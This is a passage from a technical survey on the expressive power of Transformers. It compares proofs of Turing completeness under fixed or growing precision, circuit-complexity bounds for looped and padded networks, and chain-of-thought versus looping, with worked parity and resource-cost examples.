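The memory then holds B 1 [Done] 1 0 0, and removing the markers leaves 1100, which is twelve. The real construction also adds a blank at each end in every cycle, so the head never runs out of tape.

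Each cycle simulates one step, so a run of t steps takes at most t + 1 cycles. The Transformers' width and precision depend on the size of the simulated machine's transition table, not on the input. The theorem about non-converging machines does not apply, because no single call has to produce an answer that keeps changing as its input grows. The step-by-step Transformer reads only a short segment. The deciding Transformer reads the whole memory, but it only has to check for a particular marker.

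In this design, the Transformers serve as a Turing machine's finite control, and a lookup table with one entry for each pair of state and symbol could replace them. The theorem therefore establishes that fixed-precision Transformers can reliably do this limited job, but most of the universality comes from the unlimited memory and the tools that find the head's position, which are outside the network.

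### What the experiments measured

Qiao and colleagues compared the two arrangements on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators, using Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM4.5-air. In one arrangement, the model had to answer in a single response of at most 1,024 tokens, without tools. In the other, an agent used one call to the model to choose the next operation and a second to compute it, and simple code wrote the result back into the expression. With 30 operators, the agent was more accurate by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better or did worse, because each extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

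GLM4.5-air got 72.92% of all expressions right in a single response and 83.38% as an agent. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but failures from badly formatted or cut-off answers rose from 11 to 90.

The experiment shows that splitting a calculation into short steps with external storage helped these models. It does not test the theorem, since an expression with 30 operators is far too short for the positional encoding to repeat or the softmax sum to overflow. The agent could also generate many more tokens, with up to 512 per call and two calls per operator. But only 11 of the single-response failures were formatting errors or cut-off answers, so the 1,024-token limit directly explains few of GLM4.5-air's errors.

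### Recurrent networks with growing memory

As the first section explained, a recurrent network with a fixed number of fixed-size numbers is only a finite automaton. An earlier paper, *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung and Siegelmann, 2021), similarly adds two stacks that can grow to a small recurrent network, one for the tape on each side of the head. Each number in a stack holds p tape symbols, where p is fixed. The network itself stores only the 1 to p symbols nearest the head on each side. When it runs out of symbols on one side, it takes a number from that stack, and when it has too many, it puts one back.

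For example, with p = 20 and 1,005 symbols on one side of the head, the network holds the nearest 5 and the stack holds the other 1,000 in 50 numbers. The numbers deep in the stack do not change until the head comes near them, so each step of the machine takes three network steps, however long the tape. The construction needs 54 units to simulate a universal machine with six states and four symbols. Chung and Siegelmann's network with unlimited precision and no stacks needs 40, compared with 1,058 in Siegelmann and Sontag's original network.

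They prove only that a network without the growing stacks can simulate machines with a fixed-size tape, and the number of units rises in proportion to the tape's size. They list three places a neural network can store an unlimited tape: numbers with unlimited digits, an unlimited number of units, or a separate memory that grows. The separate memory lets the network itself stay fixed, but its push and pop operations are not smooth, so ordinary gradient descent cannot train them directly.

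*Neural Computers* (2026) similarly calls a network with fixed weights Turing complete if, for any Turing machine, some starting memory makes the network emulate that machine exactly. Such a network needs infinitely many possible memory states. A Neural Turing Machine at finite precision does not meet this condition because its memory matrix has a fixed size.

### The comparison with physical computers

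The standard reply to these arguments is that every physical computer is finite too. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can be in at most about 2^(1.4 × 10^11) states, so strictly speaking it is a finite automaton. People still call its design universal, because its owner can add memory.

The blog post *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023) extends the comparison to precision, arguing that moving a Transformer to higher-precision numbers is like switching to a computer with more memory, as long as the precision stays finite. The post originally claimed that a finite-state machine can simulate any Transformer, but the author later withdrew this claim because a Transformer's architecture does not fix a maximum context window.

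This reply works against arguments that rely on the size of a particular machine. A language model with a million-token window has finitely many possible window contents, but a laptop also has finitely many possible memory states, and nobody concludes from this that laptops cannot run general programs.

The reply does not remove the linear-space bound, which holds even if the input can be arbitrarily long and hardware is unlimited. A program on a laptop can allocate more memory while it runs, whereas the input length fixes the amount of memory in the 2018 encoder.

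The reply also does not work against Qiao and colleagues' theorem, because their model already has unlimited memory for tokens and is limited by its number format. In a network like Siegelmann and Sontag's, higher precision is like more memory, since the weights stay the same and the longer computation is provably correct. A trained network has no such guarantee. Higher precision would lengthen the period of its positional encoding and delay the overflow in softmax, but its weights might still not contain a procedure that works on longer inputs.

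A laptop also has a fixed number format, and with 64-bit addresses it can label only 2^64 bytes. A program can use more by moving through external storage one block at a time, as a Turing machine moves along its tape, without numbering every location. Qiao and colleagues' agent and Chung and Siegelmann's stacks work the same way, because the network handles only the part of the tape near the head. A network with fixed-size numbers can therefore match an expandable computer if it moves through its memory step by step, but not if its encodings must distinguish every position.

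## The case for counting sequential steps instead

The looped network described earlier, which simulates a Turing machine one step per loop, needs 502,003 loops to check 500 nested pairs of parentheses. Two ordinary attention layers can do the same job if their numbers have enough bits. The first layer counts each opening parenthesis as +1 and each closing one as −1, and gives each position the average of these values up to that point. The second checks that no average is negative and that the last one is zero. Turing completeness does not measure the difference between half a million sequential steps and two, because it allows any number of steps.

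Some theorists therefore ask a narrower question about which problems a looped Transformer can solve if its loop count grows at a given rate with the input length n. They usually answer it using circuits. Kolaitis and Sengupta argue that circuits suit Transformers better than the traditional hierarchy of automata and grammars, because a layer processes all positions in parallel, whereas an automaton reads one symbol at a time.

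### One pass as a shallow circuit

The earlier limits for a single pass, AC^0 at constant precision and TC^0 at logarithmic precision, follow from the gates a circuit needs to simulate attention.

Suppose first that width and precision are both fixed. Each attention score then depends on a fixed number of bits at two positions, so a circuit of fixed size can compute it, and n² copies of that circuit compute all the scores at once. The softmax sum runs over all n positions, but only a bounded number of softmax weights can be nonzero at fixed precision, so the circuit has to count matching positions only up to some limit K. It can do this with one AND gate for each group of K positions, followed by an OR gate. This takes about n^K gates, which is polynomial in n, so one layer stays within AC^0, and so does any fixed number of layers. Parity is not in AC^0, so a transformer with a fixed number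 of layers cannot compute it on inputs of every length.

If precision grows with log n, the network can average over all n positions, and the circuit must count up to n. Majority gates can do that, so the limit rises to TC^0, which includes parity. To compute parity, a majority gate with extra constant inputs tests, for each k, whether the string has at least k ones. A string that passes the test for k and fails the test for k + 1 has exactly k ones, so an OR gate over all odd values of k determines whether the number of ones is odd.

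The AC^0 limit depends on when the network rounds. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, 2023) studies unmasked networks that store numbers in a fixed number of bits but compute averages exactly before rounding them. Such a network can take a majority vote, which no AC^0 circuit family can do. If each 1 contributes the smallest positive number in the format and each 0 contributes zero, the average rounds up to that number when more than half the bits are ones and down to zero when fewer than half are.

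Even under this more generous rule, these networks cannot compute parity. Chiang and colleagues prove that they can express only what a certain counting logic can, and this logic is strictly weaker than TC^0. Its formulas reduce to linear conditions on how often each symbol occurs at positions with a given remainder modulo a fixed number, such as "twice as many 1s as 0s". As 1s replace 0s one at a time at positions with the same remainder, the truth value of a fixed set of linear conditions can change only a bounded number of times, whereas parity changes with every replacement.

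A training experiment shows a similar pattern at short lengths. Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*, fine-tuned Qwen-3-1.7B to find the parity of strings of up to 70 digits, and it reached 53.78% accuracy, barely better than guessing. It reached 100% when they added connections from the higher layers at each token to the lower layers at the next token, which make the longest chain of operations grow with the string. The circuit bound does not explain the low accuracy without these connections, because a fixed network could count up to 70 ones and look up the answer. The experiment suggests that training found the sequential method more easily than the counting one.

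### Eight bits in three loops

A looped Transformer can compute parity by combining bits in pairs, as in this example with the string 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0. In the first loop, every second position reads the bit to its left and stores 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. In the second loop, every fourth position combines its result with the one two places to its left. In the third, position 8 combines its result with that of position 4.

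| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After loop 1 | | 1 | | 0 | | 1 | | 0 |
| After loop 2 | | | | 1 | | | | 1 |
| After loop 3 | | | | | | | | 0 |

The final 0 means that the number of ones is even, which is correct because the string has four. To combine two bits a and b, the feed-forward part computes max(0, a + b) − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. Each loop doubles the number of bits that each result covers, so 1,024 bits take ten loops and a million take 20.

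Positions must read one, two and then four places to the left, but the weights are the same in every loop. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) solves this by marking some positions as active. An active position reads the nearest active position before it, however far away that is. It then counts the active positions up to and including itself, and stays active only if the count is even. In the example, positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 are active after the first loop and have counts of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so only positions 4 and 8 stay active after the second. A marker at the end of the string collects any result that has no partner, so the string's length need not be a power of two.

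To test whether a count is even, the network has to divide, which takes seven of the block's eight layers. The counts need precision of order log n, and at that precision the same division could find the parity of the string directly, without any loops. Pairing is still useful at logarithmic precision because it also works for problems that, as far as anyone knows, have no such shortcut.

### Regular languages

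A finite automaton assigns to each symbol a function from states to states. In the parity automaton, the symbol 0 leaves the state unchanged and the symbol 1 swaps the two states. Reading a string means applying these functions one after another, and the result is the same however the network groups them, as long as it keeps them in order. The network can therefore combine functions in pairs, as it combined bits. An automaton with three states allows only 3³ = 27 functions, so a table with 27 × 27 = 729 entries covers every pair.

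With this method, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a Transformer can recognise any regular language by running the eight-layer block ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, followed by nine final layers. A million tokens require 169 layer applications, compared with a million steps for the automaton. The weights do not depend on the input length. The hardest regular languages are complete for NC¹, the class of problems that logarithmic-depth circuits with two-input gates can solve. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as most theorists expect, no fixed-depth Transformer can recognise these languages at every length.

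In an ordinary stack, where each layer has its own weights, the construction needs only 4 × log₂ n + 5 layers for a string of n tokens, with the logarithm rounded up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for strings of 64 tokens and 80 layers for about 262,000 tokens.

Merrill and Sabharwal checked whether trained networks show the same relation between depth and length. They trained ordinary Transformers, without loops, on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 even permutations of five objects. At every position the model had to output the product of all the permutations so far, which is one of the hardest regular problems. For each network size, they recorded the last position at which the best training run was at least 95% accurate.

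At a width of 512, the fitted line rises from about 23 positions with six layers to about 313 with 24, doubling every 4.8 layers. Extra width helped much less. With six layers, each doubling of the width added only about seven positions, so reaching 313 would take a width of around 2^49 if the trend continued. This agrees with the theorem that a network of fixed depth stays within TC^0 even if its width grows polynomially. The measured 4.8 layers per doubling is between the four layers needed by the construction with separate weights and the eight needed by the looped one.

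### Graph connectivity

The second problem in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* is whether a network of n points contains a path from one given point to another. The Transformer receives n² tokens, one for each pair of points (i, j), that list the direct links, followed by n³ blank tokens, one for each triple (i, k, j). In every loop, the blank token for (i, k, j) checks whether the Transformer has already found a path from i to k and one from k to j. The token for (i, j) then checks whether this is true for any k.

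Suppose links lead from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5. The first loop finds the two-link paths, such as 1 to 3 and 3 to 5. In the second loop, the blank for (1, 3, 5) reads both, and the token for (1, 5) records a four-link path. With 17 layers of preparation, two layers per loop and one final layer, a network of 100 points takes 32 layer applications, and a network of 1,000 points takes 38.

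Counting only the layers leaves out most of the computation. For 1,000 points, the construction needs a billion blank tokens, and attention between all of them requires about 10^18 scores per layer. An ordinary search program can solve the problem by reading each of the million table entries about once. The theorem shows that a short chain of dependent steps is possible with enough parallel hardware, but not that a looped Transformer is an efficient way to search a graph.

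### Padding as width, looping as depth

More generally, blank tokens give attention more pairs to compare. Without them, one attention layer compares only n² pairs for an input of n tokens, whereas a TC^0 circuit may have n³ or n^10 gates. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that with a polynomial number of blanks, fixed-depth Transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC^0. Earlier work had shown only that fixed-depth Transformers without blanks cannot solve problems outside TC^0.

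The proof uses logical formulas about positions in the string, such as "every 1 has a 0 somewhere after it", which has one variable for the position of the 1 and another for the position of the 0. On a string of 100 symbols, the network uses 10,000 blanks, one for each pair (i, j). At each blank, the network first checks whether position i holds a 1, position j holds a 0, and j comes after i. To decide whether a suitable j exists for a given i, it averages the results over all blanks with that i and checks whether the average is above zero. If the formula instead requires that most positions have some property, the network compares the average with one half. Each such operation takes one layer, and formulas of this kind define exactly the problems in TC^0.

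Looping adds depth to this width. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that padded Transformers that loop on the order of log^d n times recognise exactly the languages in TC^d, for every d ≥ 1. The upper bound, that they recognise nothing outside TC^d, follows from the circuit argument in the first section.

The other direction relies on complete problems. A problem is complete for a class if a simple translation, called a reduction, can turn every other problem in the class into it. A network that can compute the reductions and solve one complete problem can therefore solve the whole class. The proof applies this idea twice:

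1. A padded Transformer of fixed depth can compute very simple reductions, because they lie within TC^0. Under these reductions, graph connectivity is complete for NL, the problems that a machine can solve in logarithmic memory if it may guess. The connectivity construction takes log n loops, so a padded Transformer with log n loops can solve everything in NL.
2. NL includes every translation that a Turing machine can compute in logarithmic memory, so the network can now use these stronger reductions. Under them, the complete problem for TC^d is to evaluate a given circuit of depth log^d n on a given input. The looped network does this directly, computing one level of gates per loop.

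To join the two parts, the network reserves a separate group of blanks for each symbol of the translated problem. It computes these symbols in parallel, and the later layers take them as input. Like the constructions for regular languages and connectivity, this one uses hard attention, precision of order log n and the same weights at every length.

The union of the classes TC^d over all d is NC. The exponent matters in practice because, with 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10 and log² n about 100, but log³ n is close to 1,000, which is one loop per token.

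### Constant and growing precision

Merrill and Sabharwal assume hard attention and logarithmic precision. Svete and colleagues extend the theorem to softmax and to constant precision, and find that precision is the only one of these choices that affects the result:

| Loop count, of order | Constant precision | Precision growing at least as log n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AC^0 | TC^0 |
| log n | AC^1 | TC^1 |
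| log^d n | AC^d | TC^d |

These classes apply to Transformers with polynomial padding, and they are the same for softmax and average hard attention. Width beyond what the network needs to label its positions adds no computational power, and neither does precision beyond order log n. Softmax matches hard attention when the scores are scaled as described earlier, by a factor that depends on the input length. Svete and colleagues leave open whether one set of weights can do this for all lengths.

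Since TC^d lies inside AC^(d+1), a constant-precision network can make up for its lower precision by increasing its loop count by at most a factor of log n, or about 20 for a million tokens. Svete and colleagues therefore recommend that, beyond logarithmic precision, designers use any further sequential computation for loops.

The theorem relies on the earlier condition that width times precision must be at least of order log n for the network to label its positions. At constant precision, the width must therefore grow with n, so the AC^d result is about a uniform family of networks.

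Parity shows why the width grows with input length. A constant-precision network cannot count active positions, but it can find the pairs if the positional encoding contains each position in binary. If eight positions are numbered 000 to 111, partners differ only in the last digit in the first loop, only in the middle digit in the second, and only in the first digit in the third. Eight positions need three digits, and a million need 20. The encoding supplies information that the layers cannot compute, and Svete and colleagues suspect that constant-precision networks with simpler encodings might gain less from looping.

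No exact result covers padded networks whose width and precision are both fixed. Svete and colleagues think classes smaller than AC^0 will be needed to describe them. One such network simulates a Turing machine with one tape cell per position. The proof that it is universal allows one loop per machine step, so it doesn't determine what such a network can do in log n loops. Svete and colleagues also assume fixed-point arithmetic, so their upper bounds may not hold for the floating-point numbers that real models use.

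### Loops compared with written tokens

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that Transformers with a chain of thought of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in P. Padded Transformers with log^d n loops, over all d, reach only NC. If NC is smaller than P, as most theorists believe, some problems in P need more loops than any power of log n. Candidates include evaluating an arbitrary circuit and deciding whether a set of if-then rules is consistent. A looped Transformer can also reach P if it runs a polynomial number of loops.

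With equal numbers of steps, looping has the advantage because each step passes on more information. One written token from a vocabulary of 65,536 carries 16 bits, whereas one loop over 1,000 tokens at a width of 512 and 16-bit precision passes on about eight million bits.

Xu and Sato (2025) use this difference to derive a limit on short chains in *To CoT or To Loop?*. Suppose a model with a two-token vocabulary writes log₂ n tokens before it answers. For an input of 1,000 symbols, that is ten tokens, which allows only 1,024 chains. A circuit can test all of them at once by checking whether each token is the one the model would write after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes. Each check lies within TC^0, so writing log n tokens adds nothing to what one pass can do. A larger vocabulary increases the number of chains, but the number remains polynomial in n.

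A chain of log^k n tokens splits into log^(k−1) n blocks of log n tokens each, and a TC^0 circuit can replace each block. The whole chain therefore stays within TC^(k−1), whereas log^k n loops reach TC^k. For k = 1, log n loops can solve graph connectivity but log n tokens cannot, unless connectivity is in TC^0.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) describes the difference in terms of a computation's size and depth. It represents the computation as a diagram in which each node combines earlier results, so size is the number of nodes and depth is the number of levels. A chain of thought can write the value of one node per token, so its length grows with size. A looped Transformer can compute all the nodes on a level together, so its loop count grows with depth. The parity example has seven combining nodes on three levels, so it takes seven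 tokens or three loops. With 1,024 bits, it takes 1,023 tokens or ten loops.

A looped model needs no more sequential steps than a deterministic chain of thought. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), it can imitate the chain by masking its updates so that each loop fills in only the next position.

A loop takes more computation than a step in a chain of thought, because the loop recomputes every position while the chain can store earlier results and process only the new token. For 1,024 bits, ten loops update 10,240 positions and the chain updates about 1,000, so looping does about ten times the work in about a hundredth of the sequential steps. Xu and Sato defend comparing the two by steps because, they argue, a loop and a token take comparable time. Reading stored results leaves processors idle while they wait for memory, whereas a loop keeps them busy.

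Their theorems also allow the looped network to grow with the input length. In the later paper, each input length can have a different network, whose number of parameters can be proportional to the number of nodes. The earlier paper keeps the network within polynomial size by assuming that the computation never needs to hold more than order n values at once. Merrill and Sabharwal's networks need neither assumption, but they require padding the input with blanks.

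Xu and Sato tested small models on four problems that parallel algorithms can solve quickly. The word problem asks for the product of 64 elements of a group, much like the permutation task above, and edit distance is the least number of changes that turns one string into another. The figures are accuracy in percent:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 32 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problem | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
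| Graph connectivity | 95.8 | 99.0 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic | 99.4 | 99.7 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance | 72.9 | 90.7 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

On the word problem, the looped model's accuracy rose from 0.8% with four loops to 100% with six, the number of rounds needed to combine 64 elements in pairs. Looped models generally needed fewer steps for similar accuracy, although chain models with 64 tokens were more accurate than looped models with eight loops on connectivity and edit distance. Unlike the looped models, the chain models were trained to write out a sequential algorithm. For short chains, Xu and Sato either kept only some of the algorithm's steps or gradually trained the model to do without them. The low scores at 32 tokens may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to learn a shortened algorithm.

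### Random choices

Chain of thought may have an advantage that does not depend on the number of steps. A model that samples its tokens makes random choices as it writes and can base later steps on them, while a looped network is deterministic until it outputs a token.

Random choices help with approximate counting. For example, given a list of conditions that each fix the values of a few yes-or-no variables, it is intractable in general to count exactly how many assignments satisfy at least one condition. But a program that samples assignments in the right way can estimate the number to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. No one has found a deterministic method with the same guarantee.

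Xu and Sato prove that if some problems of this type have an efficient randomised approximation but no efficient deterministic one, then a chain of thought of polynomial length can solve problems that no looped Transformer can solve with polynomially many loops. The same holds for sampling evenly from a set of solutions. In their graph-colouring experiment, chain-of-thought models spread their answers more evenly over the valid colourings than looped models, which concentrated on a smaller subset.

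This theorem's condition is doubtful. Many complexity theorists conjecture that randomness never saves more than a polynomial amount of time, and the strong form of that conjecture would imply that every such problem has an efficient deterministic approximation. The gap also disappears if the looped network can read random bits, for example from its padding tokens.

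## What each proof allows to grow with the input

In 2025 Li and Wang proved that Transformers with constant-size numbers are Turing complete, and in 2026 Qiao and colleagues proved that a fixed finite-precision Transformer is not. The two theorems are compatible because they keep different parts of the network fixed. Most other apparent contradictions in this literature also come from differences in what is kept fixed.

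Cui, Wei and He (2026) apply the strictest rule in *Position*. They treat a network as one fixed system only if its weights, number format and context window stay the same for every input. If the window or precision grows with the input, they count a different model for each input length. They compare such results to a classical theorem that if a Turing machine solves a problem in time T, then for each input length a circuit with on the order of T² gates solves it too, which doesn't show that any single circuit is universal.

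### The assumptions side by side

In the table, n is the input length, t is the number of steps the simulated machine takes, and s is the number of tape cells it uses. "Fixed" means the same for every input length, and growth rates omit constant factors. In the last column, a network counts as single if one finite description, including the rule for its positional encoding, covers every input length. This rule is looser than that of Cui and colleagues.

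| Result | Weights | Bits per number | Width | Positional encoding | Workspace | Steps | Attention | Single or family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag, recurrent network | fixed | s | fixed | none | digits of two fractions | t | none | single |
| *Universal Transformers*, reduction to the Neural GPU | fixed | fixed | fixed | switched off | n rows | n loops | switched off | single |
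| Musat, one tape cell per position | fixed | fixed | fixed | relative, fixed | n + t rows | t loops | hard | single |
| Pérez and colleagues | fixed | log t | fixed | absolute, exact | n + t vectors | t vectors | hard | single |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, one token per machine step | fixed | log t | fixed | not needed | n + t tokens | t tokens | average hard | single |
| Li and Wang, one queue | fixed | fixed | fixed | relative, reset for each window | s tokens | t × s tokens | hard | family |
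| Jiang and colleagues | fixed | t | fixed | relative | exponential in t | exponential in t | softmax | single |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, without summaries | set for each time limit | log log t | log t | binary, absolute | t tokens | t tokens | softmax | family |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, padding and loops (TC^d) | fixed | log n | fixed | one rule for all lengths | polynomial in n | log^d n loops | average hard | single |
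| Svete and colleagues, constant precision (AC^d) | set for each length | fixed | log n or more | set for each length | polynomial in n | log^d n loops | softmax or average hard | family |
| Qiao and colleagues, not Turing complete | fixed | fixed | fixed | rotary, fixed and rounded | unlimited tokens | unlimited | softmax | single |

Under Cui and colleagues' rule, every positive result in the table describes a family of models, because its precision or workspace grows with the input. They include looped Transformers, since a longer input needs a longer window.

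Theorists also disagree about whether the 2018 paper assumes fixed precision. Pérez and colleagues read it that way, while Cui and colleagues list its precision as unbounded and note that the paper does not state a limit. The paper's appendix mentions finite precision only when it argues that a standard Transformer is not universal, then adds that the Universal Transformer "does not suffer from this limitation". The table follows the reading of Pérez and colleagues, because the comparison with a standard Transformer makes sense only if both models use the same kind of numbers.

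### A million cells for a billion steps

Suppose a Turing machine uses a million tape cells and runs for a billion steps. The next table lists the resources needed to simulate it in four ways, again without constant factors.

| Network | Loops or network steps | Tokens written | Context length | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped network with one tape cell per position | 10^9 | 0 | 10^6 to 10^9 positions | fixed |
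| Decoder with one token per machine step | 10^9 | 10^9 | 10^9 | about 30 |
| Li and Wang's single queue | up to 10^15 | up to 10^15 | 10^6 | fixed |
| Recurrent network with the tape in its digits | 10^9 | 0 | none | about 2 million |

The looped network's context length depends on whether it adds a blank in every loop, as Musat specifies, or only when the head reaches the end of the tape. The recurrent network splits the tape between two fractions, and one of them holds almost all of the tape when the head is at one end.

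At 100 tokens a second, the decoder would take 116 days and the single queue about 317,000 years. Li and Wang's later construction uses several queues and is much faster than the single queue. With one tape and 24 attention heads across all layers, it needs about 32 tokens per machine step, or 3 × 10^10 in total, and the window stays at a million tokens.

Looping can also shorten the window. By the theorem in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, a model with 32 heads and 30 loops per token does the same job in about a billion tokens, with a window of about 33,000. The block still runs about 3 × 10^10 times, because looping 30 times per token cuts the number of tokens by a factor of 30.

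The constant factors can matter in practice. The decoder's 30 bits are log₂ of a billion, but Merrill and Sabharwal's method of matching cell numbers needs more. Near the end of a million-cell tape, the matching score for neighbouring cells is about 5 × 10^−25 below a perfect match. Detecting that difference takes about 81 bits, more than a standard 64-bit number has.

Constructions that take the same number of steps can also differ in total work. If every token attends to all earlier ones, the decoder makes about 5 × 10^17 comparisons to simulate a billion machine steps. In Li and Wang's constructions, each head reads one token at a fixed distance, so the work per token stays constant however long the window is. Li and Wang conclude that the quadratic work of full attention does not fundamentally limit what Transformers can compute efficiently.

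### A window that never grows

Brösamle and Eckstein prove that a model that summarises its progress can simulate a Turing machine using a window proportional to the machine's memory. Cui and colleagues prove that a model that summarises can recognise only regular languages. The results differ because Brösamle and Eckstein increase the window length, along with the network's depth and width, for machines that need more memory, while Cui and colleagues keep all three fixed. Their model reads new input into the window until it is full, replaces the contents with a summary, and continues reading. Everything it remembers has to fit in the fixed window, so it is a finite automaton and cannot check whether two strings of arbitrary length are identical.

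The result changes if the unread text also serves as a queue. Cui and colleagues consider a program that shows the model the first few tokens of a string, deletes the first one, and adds the model's new token at the end. The string can be much longer than the window but never longer than the input. They prove that this system is exactly as powerful as a linear-space machine, even with a window of two tokens. If the model may add two tokens per step, the string can grow, and the system becomes Turing complete by an earlier result of Schuurmans and colleagues.

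Cui and colleagues conclude that the method of managing the context affects a deployed system's computational power more than the Transformer does. This holds for their definition of a fixed system, in which the Transformer has only finitely many possible inputs. They also point out that the conclusion becomes trivial if the program around the model is unrestricted, because a program that runs Python is universal without the model.

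### Li and Wang against Qiao and colleagues

Li and Wang's network finds the front of its queue using a mark in its positional encoding. The mark moves when the window length changes, but the learned weights stay the same. Li and Wang give an explicit formula for the encoding at each length.

If the window and the encoding stay fixed too, the proof no longer works. Suppose the network has a 1,000-token window and receives a 1,500-token input. By the time it writes its first token, the first 500 input tokens have left the window, so it gives the same output for any two inputs that differ only in those tokens.

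A longer window does not help if the network must use a fixed, rounded encoding of the kind Qiao and colleagues study. Rounded to two decimal places, their rotary encoding repeats after at most 628 positions, so a token 999 places back has the same encoding as one 371 places back. No setting of the weights can pick out the front of a 1,000-token queue by distance alone.

The disagreement is about a single number, the length of the window, which takes about 20 bits for a million-cell tape. Li and Wang build it into the architecture, while Qiao and colleagues require the network to work without it. Cui and colleagues avoid the problem by using a queue, in which the surrounding program always places the oldest tokens in the window, so the model never has to find them.

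Qiao and colleagues' theorem does not settle the question for looped networks either, because its proof covers them only if the loop count has a fixed limit. The proof goes through the layers one at a time, and each layer raises the input length at which the network must fail. With two decimal places, each layer raises it by about 6.3 million copies of the repeated string. If a looped network runs one loop per token, this threshold rises much faster than the input grows, so the input never reaches it.

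### Who decides when to stop

If someone outside the network sets the loop count, the count can carry information, as the choice of circuits can in an unrestricted circuit family. If the count for inputs of length n were even exactly when the nth Turing machine halts, a network that flips one bit per loop would solve the halting problem. Results about looped networks avoid this by setting the count to a simple function of n, such as log^d n.

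No such function exists for a universal machine, so the network has to stop itself, using either the simulated machine's halt signal or the 2018 halting unit with its preset maximum removed.

Pérez and colleagues define acceptance without a halting unit. Their network accepts a string if, for some r, its rth output belongs to a set of final vectors. Running the network and checking each output in turn will find any such r, so r supplies no extra information. They also require that a Turing machine can check for a final vector in linear time, because a more complicated test could itself do the computation.

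Li and Wang's network writes its own halt token, but someone has to choose the window before the run starts. An outside program could begin with a short window, double it whenever the simulated machine runs out of space, and restart the run. The combined system would be universal with one set of weights, but the outside program would have to reset the positional encoding each time it doubled the window.

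### Whether softmax stays sharp

Most of the constructions in the table use hard attention. In exact arithmetic, softmax approximates it less well as the input grows. Suppose the best position's score exceeds every other score by 10. That position gets about 96% of the weight among 1,000 positions but about 2% among a million, because the small weights of the others add up. To keep the weight concentrated, the score gap has to grow with the logarithm of the input length.

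The length-dependent scaling that Svete and colleagues use has this effect, but it produces a family of softmax networks that varies with input length. The factor can also become very large in constructions with shrinking gaps. Merrill and Sabharwal's scores would need a factor of about 5 × 10^25 in the million-cell example. Brösamle and Eckstein add that the converted weights no longer work for every length.

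Rounding can stop attention from spreading out as the input grows, provided that one position's score leads all the others by a large enough fixed margin. In the arithmetic of Qiao and colleagues, the network subtracts the highest score from all scores, exponentiates, and cuts the results off after a fixed number of decimals. With two decimals, a position that trails by 5 gets e^−5 ≈ 0.0067, which becomes 0. The best position then has a weight of exactly 1, however many other positions there are. In 32-bit arithmetic, a lead of a little over 100 has the same effect.

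Each head in the networks of Musat and of Li and Wang has one best match, so softmax is not the main obstacle for them. The overflow in Qiao and colleagues' proof occurs only when thousands of positions have positive weight, which happens because the positional encoding repeats. Musat's encoding marks only the immediate neighbours, so it never repeats.

Jiang and colleagues' proof uses softmax to count, so it doesn't need sharp attention. Brösamle and Eckstein know of no other proof that a single softmax Transformer is Turing complete with the same weights at every length. In the million-cell example, the construction would need a number of tokens exponential in a billion.

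### What would settle the 2018 claim

A proof of the 2018 claim in its strongest form would have to describe one network and specify:

- the weights, width and number format, including when the network rounds and in what order it adds;
- one positional encoding for every length, which does not depend on how much memory the computation will use;
- a rule for adding blank positions during the run;
- a halting unit that can run without a preset maximum;
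- softmax attention whose scaling does not depend on the input length.

No such proof is possible for the feed-forward encoder as Dehghani and colleagues published it if the network rounds the position signal to a fixed number of bits before adding the step signal. The position signal then has finitely many values, so two positions in a long enough input share one. As with the two parentheses strings described earlier, swapping the symbols at those positions does not change the end marker's result, unless rounding depends on the order of addition. The network therefore cannot always decide whether an a comes before a b, which a three-state automaton can do.

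Relative positions remove the obstacle, and Musat's construction comes closest to the required proof. It still assumes hard attention and allows exact arithmetic, although scaled softmax and fixed-size numbers can replace them, as explained earlier. None of the works compared here makes both replacements in full for a network that also has the layer normalisation and the halting unit of 2018.

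## What sharing weights across layers costs and gains

The 2018 argument for universality relies on the layers sharing one set of weights and on the number of loops being able to grow with the input. Sharing weights makes unlimited depth possible but doesn't guarantee it. The 2018 translation model, for example, shared weights but had no halting mechanism to vary the number of loops with the input.

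Sharing also limits the network, because one layer has to do every job that separate layers would do. In theory, making the shared layer wider or giving it more heads removes this limitation. But a wider layer takes more compute to run, and the results of comparing trained models depend on whether the experimenters hold parameters or compute constant.

### A stack packed into one layer

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea cite a 2019 result by Bai and colleagues that a Transformer with shared weights and a wide enough state can simulate any ordinary Transformer. The construction places the layers side by side. If the original network applies three different layers f, g and h to an input x, the repeated layer contains all three sets of weights and keeps three blocks of numbers at each position. In every loop, the first block becomes f(x), the second becomes g of the first block's previous contents,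 and the third becomes h of the second block's previous contents.

| After loop | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f(x) | not yet meaningful | not yet meaningful |
| 2 | f(x) | g(f(x)) | not yet meaningful |
| 3 | f(x) | g(f(x)) | h(g(f(x))) |

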